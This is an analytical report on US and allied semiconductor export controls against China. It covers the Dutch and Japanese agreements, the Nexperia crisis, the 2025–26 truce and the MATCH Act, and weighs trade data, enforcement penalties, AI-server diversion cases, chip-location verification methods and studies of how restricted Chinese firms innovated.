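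### Threat, pressure and compensation

If allies cooperate because they share the American view of China as a military threat, they are likely to adopt similar controls without much prompting and keep them even when the United States wavers. If American legal pressure is the reason, they are likely to cooperate most where their products depend on American technology, and to look for ways to avoid the controls.

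Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the controls impose uneven costs on allied economies, and that the United States must acknowledge and offset these costs if it wants the coalition to last.

An invented example shows how uneven costs can prevent an agreement that would benefit the coalition as a whole. Suppose a ban on selling certain machines gives the American, Japanese and Dutch governments extra security that each values at $3 billion a year:

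| | Benefit | Lost sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3 billion | $1 billion | +$2 billion |
| Japan | $3 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
| Netherlands | $3 billion | $4 billion | −$1 billion |

The three countries together gain $2 billion, but the Dutch government would refuse. If the United States transferred $1.5 billion to the Netherlands, both would be half a billion better off than without the ban.

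The United States could compensate allies for their losses without paying cash, by offering lower tariffs, exemptions from its own licensing or easier access to AI chips. Park notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given trusted allies broader access to American technology. Any such bargain is difficult because the Dutch government and ASML know more about their losses than American officials do, and have a reason to exaggerate them.

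### The understanding of 2023

The United States' January 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands is the best evidence for a shared sense of threat. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) attributes the agreement to persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and a clear national security justification. She also thinks the governments had built goodwill by working together on sanctions against Russia. She calls the agreement a political success because it produced joint controls in peacetime, outside the standing regimes, for a problem specific to China.

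But the allied rules were narrower than the American ones, which a shared threat does not explain. Kilcrease points out that Japan and the Netherlands never barred their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip plants. Park reports that some Japanese politicians and business leaders feared provoking China and harming firms that rely on Chinese customers.

The Dutch rule's narrow scope meant that it cost ASML, the country's largest company, little at first. In 2024, the rule's first full year, China still bought most of the immersion machines that ASML sold. The Dutch government's agreement to this rule is therefore weaker evidence of how it would respond to an expensive one.

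Legal pressure may also have helped. The United States had already shown with Huawei that it could restrict goods made abroad, so both governments knew it might act without them if the talks failed. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much this mattered.

### Nexperia

Two years later, American legal pressure contributed to a crisis in the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, makes simple, cheap chips for car parts such as airbags and lights. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) describes how the crisis began. BIS had put Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia itself could still buy American goods until September 2025, when the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to subsidiaries like it.

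At the end of September, the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October, Nexperia's Chinese chief executive lost his post, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, where the company sends more than 70% of its chips for assembly, testing or packaging. Carmakers could not simply buy similar chips elsewhere, because car parts have to pass demanding reliability tests. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close.

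The Dutch government denied that it had acted because of American pressure. But according to court documents that Tan cites, Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might escape the American restrictions if it removed its chief executive. The documents suggest that the rule influenced the Dutch decision, but not that it was the only reason. The government also said it feared losing the company's technology and production to China.

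The pressure therefore got an ally to act, but China's retaliation hurt European carmakers. China agreed to resume some shipments on 1 November, after the American and Chinese presidents reached a truce. The Dutch government later gave up its control of Nexperia as a gesture of goodwill.

Tan concludes that unilateral controls can be counterproductive. The case only partly supports this, because China imposed its ban after the Dutch takeover, and the Affiliates Rule alone might not have provoked one. Tan's complaint about coordination is more convincing. The Dutch government knew the rule was coming, but the allies had no plan for Chinese retaliation.

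As a remedy, Tan proposes that allies threaten joint retaliation. If China cut off one member's chips, all of them would withhold goods that China finds hard to replace, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. The threat might deter China, but only if Japanese and German exporters were willing to lose sales over a dispute between China and the Netherlands. Their governments would face the same uneven costs that make the chip controls hard to agree on.

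### The truce of November 2025

In the truce, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and lowered some tariffs. China suspended its broad October rules on rare earths and promised to curb the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl, an opioid. The allies had to accept the results of a deal between the two countries.

When the suspensions ran out in November 2026, both governments extended them, but only for about two months:

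| Suspended measure | Old end date | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth rules of October 2025 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Chinese export ban on 16 American organisations | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

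The Bureau of Industry and Security published the American extension on the day China announced most of its own extensions. The Chinese dates come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and 王's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). According to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), the two presidents expected to meet again soon. A short extension let each side keep its threat for that meeting, but it left companies in allied countries unable to plan more than a few weeks ahead.

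The truce makes it harder for American officials to persuade allies that the controls are purely about security. They had described the Affiliates Rule as necessary to stop listed companies from evading restrictions, then suspended it in return for minerals. Tan makes a similar objection to the sale of H200 processors to China. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make the H200, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell those machines to China. Dutch officials may reasonably ask why ASML should lose Chinese sales while NVIDIA gains them.

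However, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all kept their main controls on chipmaking machines throughout the truce. If allies had been cooperating only under American pressure, some might have relaxed their rules when American policy became less consistent. The Dutch and Japanese decisions to keep their controls suggest that both governments do see a threat, or at least expect the pressure to return.

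### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced a bill to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment up to the American level, according to the Office of Sen. Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gives 13 April as the date of introduction. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, leads the companion bill in the House.

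The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt restrictions comparable to America's. If an ally did not make enough progress, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that ally's equipment, which is currently optional. The bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). MeriTalk reports that it also tightens restrictions on five Chinese companies and their subsidiaries: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

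The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that American and allied firms should not be able to sell China machines it cannot build itself (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). Senator Ricketts says Chinese buyers use front companies to evade restrictions on named firms (Office of Rep. Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). He also says the present rules put American companies at a disadvantage because allied governments restrict their own toolmakers less.

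The sponsors are right that the rules are uneven, but some of the bill's supporters also have local interests. CXMT and YMTC compete with the American memory maker Micron. Micron is based in Idaho, which sponsor Jim Risch represents, and is building factories in New York, which sponsor Chuck Schumer represents.

#### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch government first tried to show that the bill was unnecessary. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains and also includes Japan and South Korea. Darroch reports that Dutch ministers hoped membership would reassure Congress. Joining was a small concession compared with giving up ASML's Chinese sales. Also in June, ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*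 (2026).

By November the Dutch government was rejecting the bill outright. On the 26th the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). These objections concern who decides Dutch policy as well as revenue, so compensation alone might not satisfy the government.

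Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and TRUMPF supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that there was no leakage from the EU. The U.S. bill's sponsors count as leakage even sales that EU rules are designed to allow, such as ASML selling an immersion machine to a Chinese plant, and they want to stop them.

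Japan's position is less clear. The bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, so Japan may have as much to lose as the Netherlands. But it relies more directly on American forces for its defence and has its own dispute with China, which gives it less reason to quarrel with Washington in public. It may prefer to bargain quietly, as it did in 2023.

#### The defence bill

Members of Congress often attach other measures to the annual defence bill because few of their colleagues want to vote against it. Sjoerdsma told parliament that linking the MATCH Act to this bill had made the act much more likely to pass. Support for the act had also grown in November, after press reports linked NVIDIA's leadership to a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China.

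The House had passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, IO+ reports. On 8 December negotiators for the House and Senate finished a common text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report that relies on other news outlets.

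The bill had not become law by 9 December, when it was due before a House committee, with final votes in both chambers still to come. If Congress passes it that month and the 150 days start when the president signs it, allies will have until about May 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue for changes. Delay might not help him much, because two of the bill's main sponsors are among the Democrats who take control of Congress in January.

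### Would compulsion close the gaps?

Compulsion has worked quickly when a company could not replace what the United States threatened to withdraw. TSMC could not make advanced chips without American equipment, so it gave up Huawei as a customer within months. In 2018 many large European companies left Iran to avoid American sanctions, even though an EU law forbade them to comply. They valued access to American customers and banks more than their Iranian business.

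The main objection is that foreign firms will respond by removing American parts from their products. The satellite rules of 1999 had this effect, at least in part. Removing American technology from ASML's machines would be much harder. ASML would have to replace the components that only American firms make and also buy its chips from plants with no American tools, and no such plants make every chip it uses.

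ASML is therefore unlikely to escape the MATCH Act by redesigning its present machines. Firms are more likely to avoid the Act with simpler equipment and with machines they have not yet designed. A Japanese toolmaker choosing between an American pump and an equally good German one would have a reason to take the German one, and over ten or fifteen years many such choices could considerably reduce American power.

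Stanciuc reports a different objection from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that limiting sales would push Chinese firms to build their own machines faster. Dassen has an interest in saying so, but a ban would indeed give Chinese toolmakers more customers. It would also deprive Chinese chip plants of equipment in the meantime, so the case for the bill depends partly on whether that temporary shortage matters more than later competition from Chinese toolmakers.

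Forcing an ally may also weaken enforcement. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the bill's breadth and diplomatic approach raise serious questions for European allies. American officials need Dutch customs officers and investigators to trace machines and spare parts, and a government that considers the rule illegitimate may give them less help. Dutch cooperation matters most for servicing, because American law can cover a repair that needs American parts and software but has less power over a Dutch engineer who only gives advice.

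The bill would probably stop most new sales of immersion machines for several years, because ASML cannot do without its American suppliers. It would do less to restrict repairs and the transfer of know-how, and it would reduce the goodwill that the United States may need from allies for the next control. A negotiated agreement with some compensation would do less harm in the long run, but the bill's sponsors can fairly reply that three years of negotiation after 2023 did not close the servicing gap.

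### Public refusals and private bargains

The Dutch government's public statements are only a rough guide to what it will accept. In November, Sjoerdsma said that talks with the United States were making good progress, and his ministry called the bill's reach unacceptable. A minister who expects to compromise still has good reason to sound firm beforehand, to get better terms and to satisfy parliament. Fear of China can also keep a government quiet about its restrictions, as when the Dutch government withheld EUV machines without announcing a ban.

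Chinese state media reported many of the European objections, and they have an interest in making the allies look divided. Dutch news outlets report much the same opposition, so the quotations are probably genuine, but Xinhua reports little about what European officials have agreed to do.

Published rules and licence decisions are better evidence of commitment than public statements, because the government has to give something up to make them. But a refused licence does not show whether Dutch officials were worried about China or responding to US pressure. The Nexperia court documents are valuable because they record something officials said in private that was hard to reconcile with the government's public denial.

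## Trade figures and enforcement cases

Customs offices record monthly trade by product and country. Economists can use these records to check whether trade with China changed when export controls changed. The records seldom show who ultimately received the goods, so researchers also rely on company accounts, court cases and dismantled products.

### How exports changed after the American rules

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers monthly exports from seven exporters between January 2017 and August 2024, under 32 product codes (17 for equipment, 13 for chips and related parts, and two for wafers and chemicals). It examines four waves of American rules that applied to buyers throughout China: the June 2020 limits on goods for military use, the August 2022 licence requirement for NVIDIA's best processors,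 and the broader rules on chips and machines that took effect in October 2022 and November 2023.

Chip trade rises and falls for many reasons, so a simple comparison of exports before and after a rule would be misleading. Bonnet and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons, between China and other destinations and between controlled and uncontrolled products. This example uses invented changes in one country's exports:

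| | Controlled machines | Uncontrolled machines |
|---|---|---|
| Change in sales to China | +80% | +20% |
| Change in sales elsewhere | +20% | 0% |
| China relative to elsewhere | 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5 | 1.2 / 1.0 = 1.2 |

Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the method would attribute a 25% rise to the rules. It allows for a worldwide boom in the controlled machines and for a general rise in Chinese demand. The actual estimates were these:

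| Exporter | Equipment to China | Chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −22% |
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The evidence for the fall in American chip exports to China is fairly weak. The estimated fall of 21.6% just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, because chance alone would produce a result that large slightly more than 5% of the time. A second method, which weights small and large trade flows equally, shows a clearer fall of 36%. But these exports began to drop in the second half of 2021, a year before the main rules, while American chip exports to the rest of the world held steady, so something other than those rules may explain part of the fall.

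Bonnet and colleagues also calculate the export tax that would have reduced American chip sales by the same amount. They assume that sales fall by 5% for every 1% of tax, so a 21.6% fall corresponds to a tax of 4.3%. This seems low because it is an average over all chips, from the A100, which BIS in effect banned, to simple washing-machine controllers, which exporters could still sell freely. The product codes also leave out finished computers, so the study does not count servers full of AI processors.

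For equipment, the six exporters other than the United States sold China 66.2% more than the comparison predicted. That is about $11.5 billion a year above their earlier average. The extra sales cannot mainly have been backfilling (replacing lost American sales), because American equipment exports did not clearly fall. Chinese chipmakers were buying more machines in total. In December 2023, China's equipment imports were nearly double those of a year earlier.

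### Stockpiling and other explanations

Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy early. American officials had said they would update the controls every year, and the Japanese and Dutch rules were on the way. Bonnet and colleagues found that equipment exports began to rise strongly about eight months after a rule took effect. For the October 2022 controls, that was June 2023, just before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect.

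Toolmakers also noticed the stockpiling. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, both Dutch toolmakers, said they expected Chinese purchases to fall soon. A month later an executive at Lam Research described "inventory stocking", according to CSIS.

If stockpiling was important, purchases should have weakened later. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, although larger sales to other customers would also reduce that share. But stockpiling cannot be the whole explanation. CSIS found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016, well before there were broad controls to anticipate.

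The product codes also make the trade figures hard to interpret. Only five of the 17 equipment codes included machines that the American rules targeted, and those five also cover unrestricted machines. One code covers most of the machines in a chip plant, from the newest immersion scanner to an old etcher. A surge in European exports under that code could therefore consist entirely of legal sales.

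Figures from the House Select Committee on the CCP suggest that Chinese customers responded to Dutch export restrictions on ASML's immersion machines by buying the best model the restrictions did not cover. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for that model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled, while orders for two newer models that the Dutch government had restricted fell to zero. China's share of all the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

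The method also cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from a rise in Chinese demand for these machines. The Chinese government was subsidising new chip plants in the same years, and those plants would have needed machines even without the rules. When Bonnet and colleagues compared the controlled machines only with products in the same broader customs group, the estimated rise shrank from 66% to about 37%.

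They conclude that governments would probably achieve more by coordinating their controls. Yet they link the October 2022 rules to a 28% rise in total sales and the November 2023 rules to a 74% rise, even though the Netherlands and Japan had their own rules by November 2023. Coordination did little to hold back total sales because the allied rules left out so many useful machines.

### American machines from Singapore and Malaysia

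By 2025 China was importing far more chipmaking equipment from two Southeast Asian countries than from the United States. These customs figures come from a Nikkei Asia analysis in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*:

| Shipped from | Value in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $5.7 billion | Up 17% |
| Malaysia | $3.4 billion | More than doubled |
| United States | About $2 billion | Down 34% |

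Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, says that American toolmakers' new factories are the main reason for the rise. Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore, and Lam Research is expanding in Malaysia. When one of these factories ships a machine to Shanghai, Chinese customs does not count it as an import from the United States. The rise alone therefore does not show that American machines are being rerouted to China.

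The companies' accounts support him. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years, more than nine times the value of direct American shipments. Even shipments from all three countries together totalled only $11.1 billion. The rest of the revenue probably includes servicing and machines from factories elsewhere, and the companies' financial years do not match the calendar year. The fall in direct shipments is therefore poor evidence that China is getting less American equipment.

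Bonnet and colleagues looked for signs of rerouting up to 2024. American exports of chips and equipment to Southeast Asia did not clearly change after the rules. The other exporters' equipment sales to the region rose by 21% or 36%, depending on the comparison, but the increase could be due to new factories there as easily as to resale to China.

### Sales to restricted companies

Customs figures don't name the buyer, but toolmakers know their customers. The House committee obtained sales data from the five largest. Together they earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39% of their revenue and 66% more than they had earned there in 2022. Part of the money came from Chinese companies that were already on an American restricted list when they bought:

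| Seller | Sales to restricted companies, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together | $786 million |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |

The three American firms' sales to such companies had fallen by 56% since 2022, while those of Tokyo Electron and ASML had more than tripled. The committee concludes that American lists restrain American firms and leave the business to others. This is plausible for Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with the American firms, but less so for ASML, which has no American rival in lithography.

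The committee does not allege that any of these sales were illegal. It also counts companies that appear only on the Treasury's list of restricted investments or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, neither of which is an export ban.

BIS often allows sales even to companies on the Entity List. It added SMIC to the list in December 2020, but with a presumption of refusal only for equipment needed specifically to make chips at 10 nm and below. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the others were pending or returned without a decision. A second toolmaker received 39 approvals and five refusals from 66 applications. The approved machines were very probably for making older chips, though a plant may be able to use some of them to make newer ones.

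Lists of companies also go out of date. Lam Research's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all companies on a restricted list by February 2025, including those not yet listed when they bought, rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that new companies were taking over the role of the listed ones. Some of the new companies may simply have been building new plants, but American officials later linked several of them to Huawei's network of chipmakers.

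### Fines for illegal exports

Some sales did break the rules. In February 2026 BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million against Applied Materials, the second-largest it had ever imposed. The company had sent SMIC equipment worth about $126 million in 56 shipments, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed.

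The machines, which fire charged atoms into silicon, came from a South Korean plant, so Applied Materials believed it did not need an American licence. Supply Chain Dive reports that BIS disagreed because the company had begun building them in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and had sent the remaining parts to South Korea only to finish them. The same question could arise for machines from Singapore and Malaysia, and the answer would depend on how much of the work takes place in the United States.

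BIS can also fine foreign companies. It penalised the German firm Bosch for sales to Huawei, according to Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (2026). The third case below, against the disk-drive maker Seagate, appears in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

| Company | Buyer | Value of sales | Period of sales | Penalty |
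|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | SMIC | $126 million | 2020–2022 | $252 million in 2026 |
| Bosch | Huawei | $72 million | 2020–2024 | $36 million in 2026 |
| Seagate | Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | 2020–2021 | $300 million in 2023 |

In each case the buyer received the goods years before the seller paid the fine, so the fine can deter other sellers but does not undo the transfer. Bosch's fine was half the value of the penalized sales and Seagate's was little more than a quarter, so a seller who expected to be caught only occasionally might still have found such sales profitable.

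### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In 2024 the research firm TechInsights uncovered the largest known failure of the chip controls. It opened Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but it had made matching dies for a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo. It suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery.

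Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In April 2025, a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post gave a researcher's higher estimate of nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design, most of which probably reached Huawei.

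Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so two million dies would be enough for a million processors if none were lost in packaging. American officials thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI processors in China during 2025, according to the House committee. Huawei may therefore have obtained as many dies through one failure to identify a customer as it could make domestically in five years at that rate.

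TechInsights later found TSMC dies and older Samsung and SK Hynix memory in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This is strong evidence of where the parts came from, but a few samples are not enough to estimate what proportion of Huawei's processors contain foreign parts. A teardown also cannot establish whether a company bought a part legally before a ban.

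Trade records would not have exposed the problem, because TSMC was shipping chips to a customer that was allowed to buy them and had told TSMC what they were for. TSMC warns that it has limited control over where its chips end up.

The November 2026 rule on advanced chips addresses this weakness by stopping foundries from relying on a customer's stated specifications. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The pause affected chips at 16 and 14 nm, which also go into phones, televisions and cars. Stricter checks can therefore delay a great deal of ordinary trade, at least until foundries work out how to carry them out.

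### AI servers sent on to China

NVIDIA's processors are harder to track than chipmaking machines. ASML's engineers visit its machines to service them, so the company usually knows where they are, but a server containing NVIDIA's processors can pass through several owners before anyone switches it on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that NVIDIA sells to server builders and distributors, and that the distributors sell to many smaller resellers. Under American rules, NVIDIA is generally responsible for a later resale only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer planned to divert the goods.

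In the best-known case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Fox News describes the whole amount as diverted, including $510 million within a few weeks of 2025. The Washington Times (2026) describes the $2.5 billion only as purchases, which is the safer reading until a court has heard the evidence.

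On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the case. They allege that he paid for servers and arranged their shipment to China for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Prosecutors also say that one of his own companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The Super Micro co-founder is awaiting trial.

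Prosecutors have not accused NVIDIA. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that diversion is hard to control because it probably happens at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, but the description fits how NVIDIA's processors are sold. NVIDIA eventually stopped supplying Megaspeed, which suggests a seller can sometimes learn enough to act.

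*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) describes two other cases involving similar routes through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over shipments that had allegedly continued for almost three years. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business over servers worth more than $300 million. In both cases investigators used records to reconstruct the shipments months or years later.

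### How much goes undetected

These cases show that large diversions are possible, but not how much reaches China in total. If investigators caught half of all diversion and found $1 billion worth of servers, the total would be $2 billion. If they caught a tenth, it would be $10 billion. Nobody knows the real proportion, so proven cases set only a minimum. Charges that have not reached a verdict do not yet count toward it.

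Adding up the cases would not give a reliable minimum either, because the same servers may appear in more than one investigation or estimate. For example, according to one widely reported figure, NVIDIA processors worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, and some of those could have been in the servers in the Super Micro case. A rise in prosecutions is also hard to interpret, since it could result from more smuggling or better detective work.

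The known amounts are still large enough to matter. If a server with eight NVIDIA processors costs $300,000 (an assumed price), $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 processors. That is a third of the 200,000 that American officials thought Huawei could make in 2025, and NVIDIA's are more powerful than Huawei's.

### Checking where processors are

Better verification could catch diversion sooner and make the total amount diverted easier to estimate. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think BIS or private auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate visits to data centres as effective but expensive, and checks of shipping documents as weak, because people can forge documents and hide who owns a company.

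Inspectors could check a random sample of processors instead of every one. If a tenth of a data centre's processors were missing, checking 30 serial numbers at random would reveal at least one gap 96% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be 26%. These figures assume that inspectors can trust what they see. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors would therefore have to test whether the equipment works, or ask the owner to return a few randomly chosen processors at short notice.

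Another method uses the speed of light to check a processor's location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so it can reach a processor 100 kilometres away and return in that time. If a processor that is supposed to be in Malaysia answers a trusted server nearby within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from that server. A processor in Beijing, over 4,000 kilometres away, would need at least 40 milliseconds. To stop another device from answering in its place, the processor would sign its reply with a secret key stored in the chip.

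Real networks add delays, so the verifier has to allow extra time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the processor's package to make the delays more regular. In their simulations, this method rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away, while ordinary 5G did so only at 2,000 kilometres. They have not tested it on real processors. It would require a private 5G station at each approved site and would not cover processors already sold.

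A location check does not work while a processor sits unpowered in a warehouse or a shipping container, although a long gap in its responses could prompt an inspection. The check also cannot show who is renting the processor remotely. To find that out, auditors would have to compare the computing power a cloud company sells with its list of customers. BIS has too few staff to do much of this itself, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors. That could speed up checks, but BIS would still have to investigate what the auditors found.

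## Studies of firms under export controls

Trade records can show that a machine never reached China, but not how the intended buyer responded. The buyer might have cut production or assigned more engineers to develop a substitute. To find out, economists have studied company accounts and patent records.

Huawei's spending on research and development (R&D) rose after BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2019, but more slowly than before. Huawei spent 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025). That is growth of about 12% a year, compared with about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the listing led Huawei to spend more. Measuring the listing's effect would require knowing what Huawei would have spent without it.

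Nobody can observe what restricted firms would have done without the control, so economists compare them with similar firms that were not restricted. This method is called difference-in-differences, and Bonnet and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between products and destinations. Suppose restricted firms raise their R&D from $10 million to $16 million each, while the unrestricted firms go from $10 million to $14 million. The estimated effect of the control is the extra $2 million per firm. This estimate is right only if R&D would have grown by the same amount in both groups without the control. Researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but they prove little if American officials restrict a firm because they expect it to do well.

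### The 2007 rule on military use

A June 2007 BIS rule offers an unusually good comparison. It required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they would go to military use in China. The draft covered goods under 77 customs codes. After companies commented, officials reviewed the list and dropped 18.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, followed about 10,000 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2013. The affected firms had imported at least one of the controlled goods before 2007. The comparison firms had imported some of the dropped goods but none of the controlled ones. Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms changed like this:

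| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The rule restricted only military uses, but exporters had trouble telling which Chinese customers had military ties, and many avoided any sale that looked risky. The affected Chinese firms did not make up the loss by buying more from other countries.

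The percentage increases in patenting look large partly because the baseline was low. In an average year before 2007, 12% of the firms applied for any patent, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points.

The estimated fall in imports is probably too large. By definition, the comparison firms had bought none of the controlled goods before 2007, so their purchases could not fall. Every affected firm had bought some, and those that needed the goods only once would have stopped buying them even without the rule. The controlled goods' share of China's imports from the United States did drop after 2007, so the rule probably reduced trade, but perhaps by less than estimated.

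The results on innovation do not have this flaw. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a closely similar one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending could have been due to chance. The number of patents that Chinese examiners later granted also rose. Since Chinese law bars patents on anything already public anywhere in the world, simple copying of foreign inventions is unlikely to explain the increase.

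Domestic suppliers of the controlled goods seem to have responded even more strongly. Their patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled, from roughly two a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. But the tax records that identify the suppliers begin only in 2014. They would include a firm that learned to make the controlled goods after 2007 and won customers, but might miss one that tried and failed, so the sample may overrepresent successful firms.

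Liu and colleagues leave open whether the research led to lasting productivity gains. The fall in sales suggests that the research did not fully make up for the lost imports in the first six years.

### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List affects far fewer firms, but its effect on each one is larger. Researchers disagree about whether listed firms innovate more or less as a result.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listed firms innovated less. It identified 182 listed firms that regularly applied for patents, and compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. The listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for how often later patents cited them.

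The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing American collaborators hurt their research more than losing American goods. On average, the listed firms also worked more with inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other advanced Asian economies afterward, so expertise from elsewhere could partly replace American expertise.

Other researchers found that innovation increased. Hu, Zeng and Zhang, in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, report that R&D spending relative to firm size rose by 16.58% in the year after listing. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that patent applications and R&D increased among publicly traded firms, mainly those with strong competitors and high production costs.

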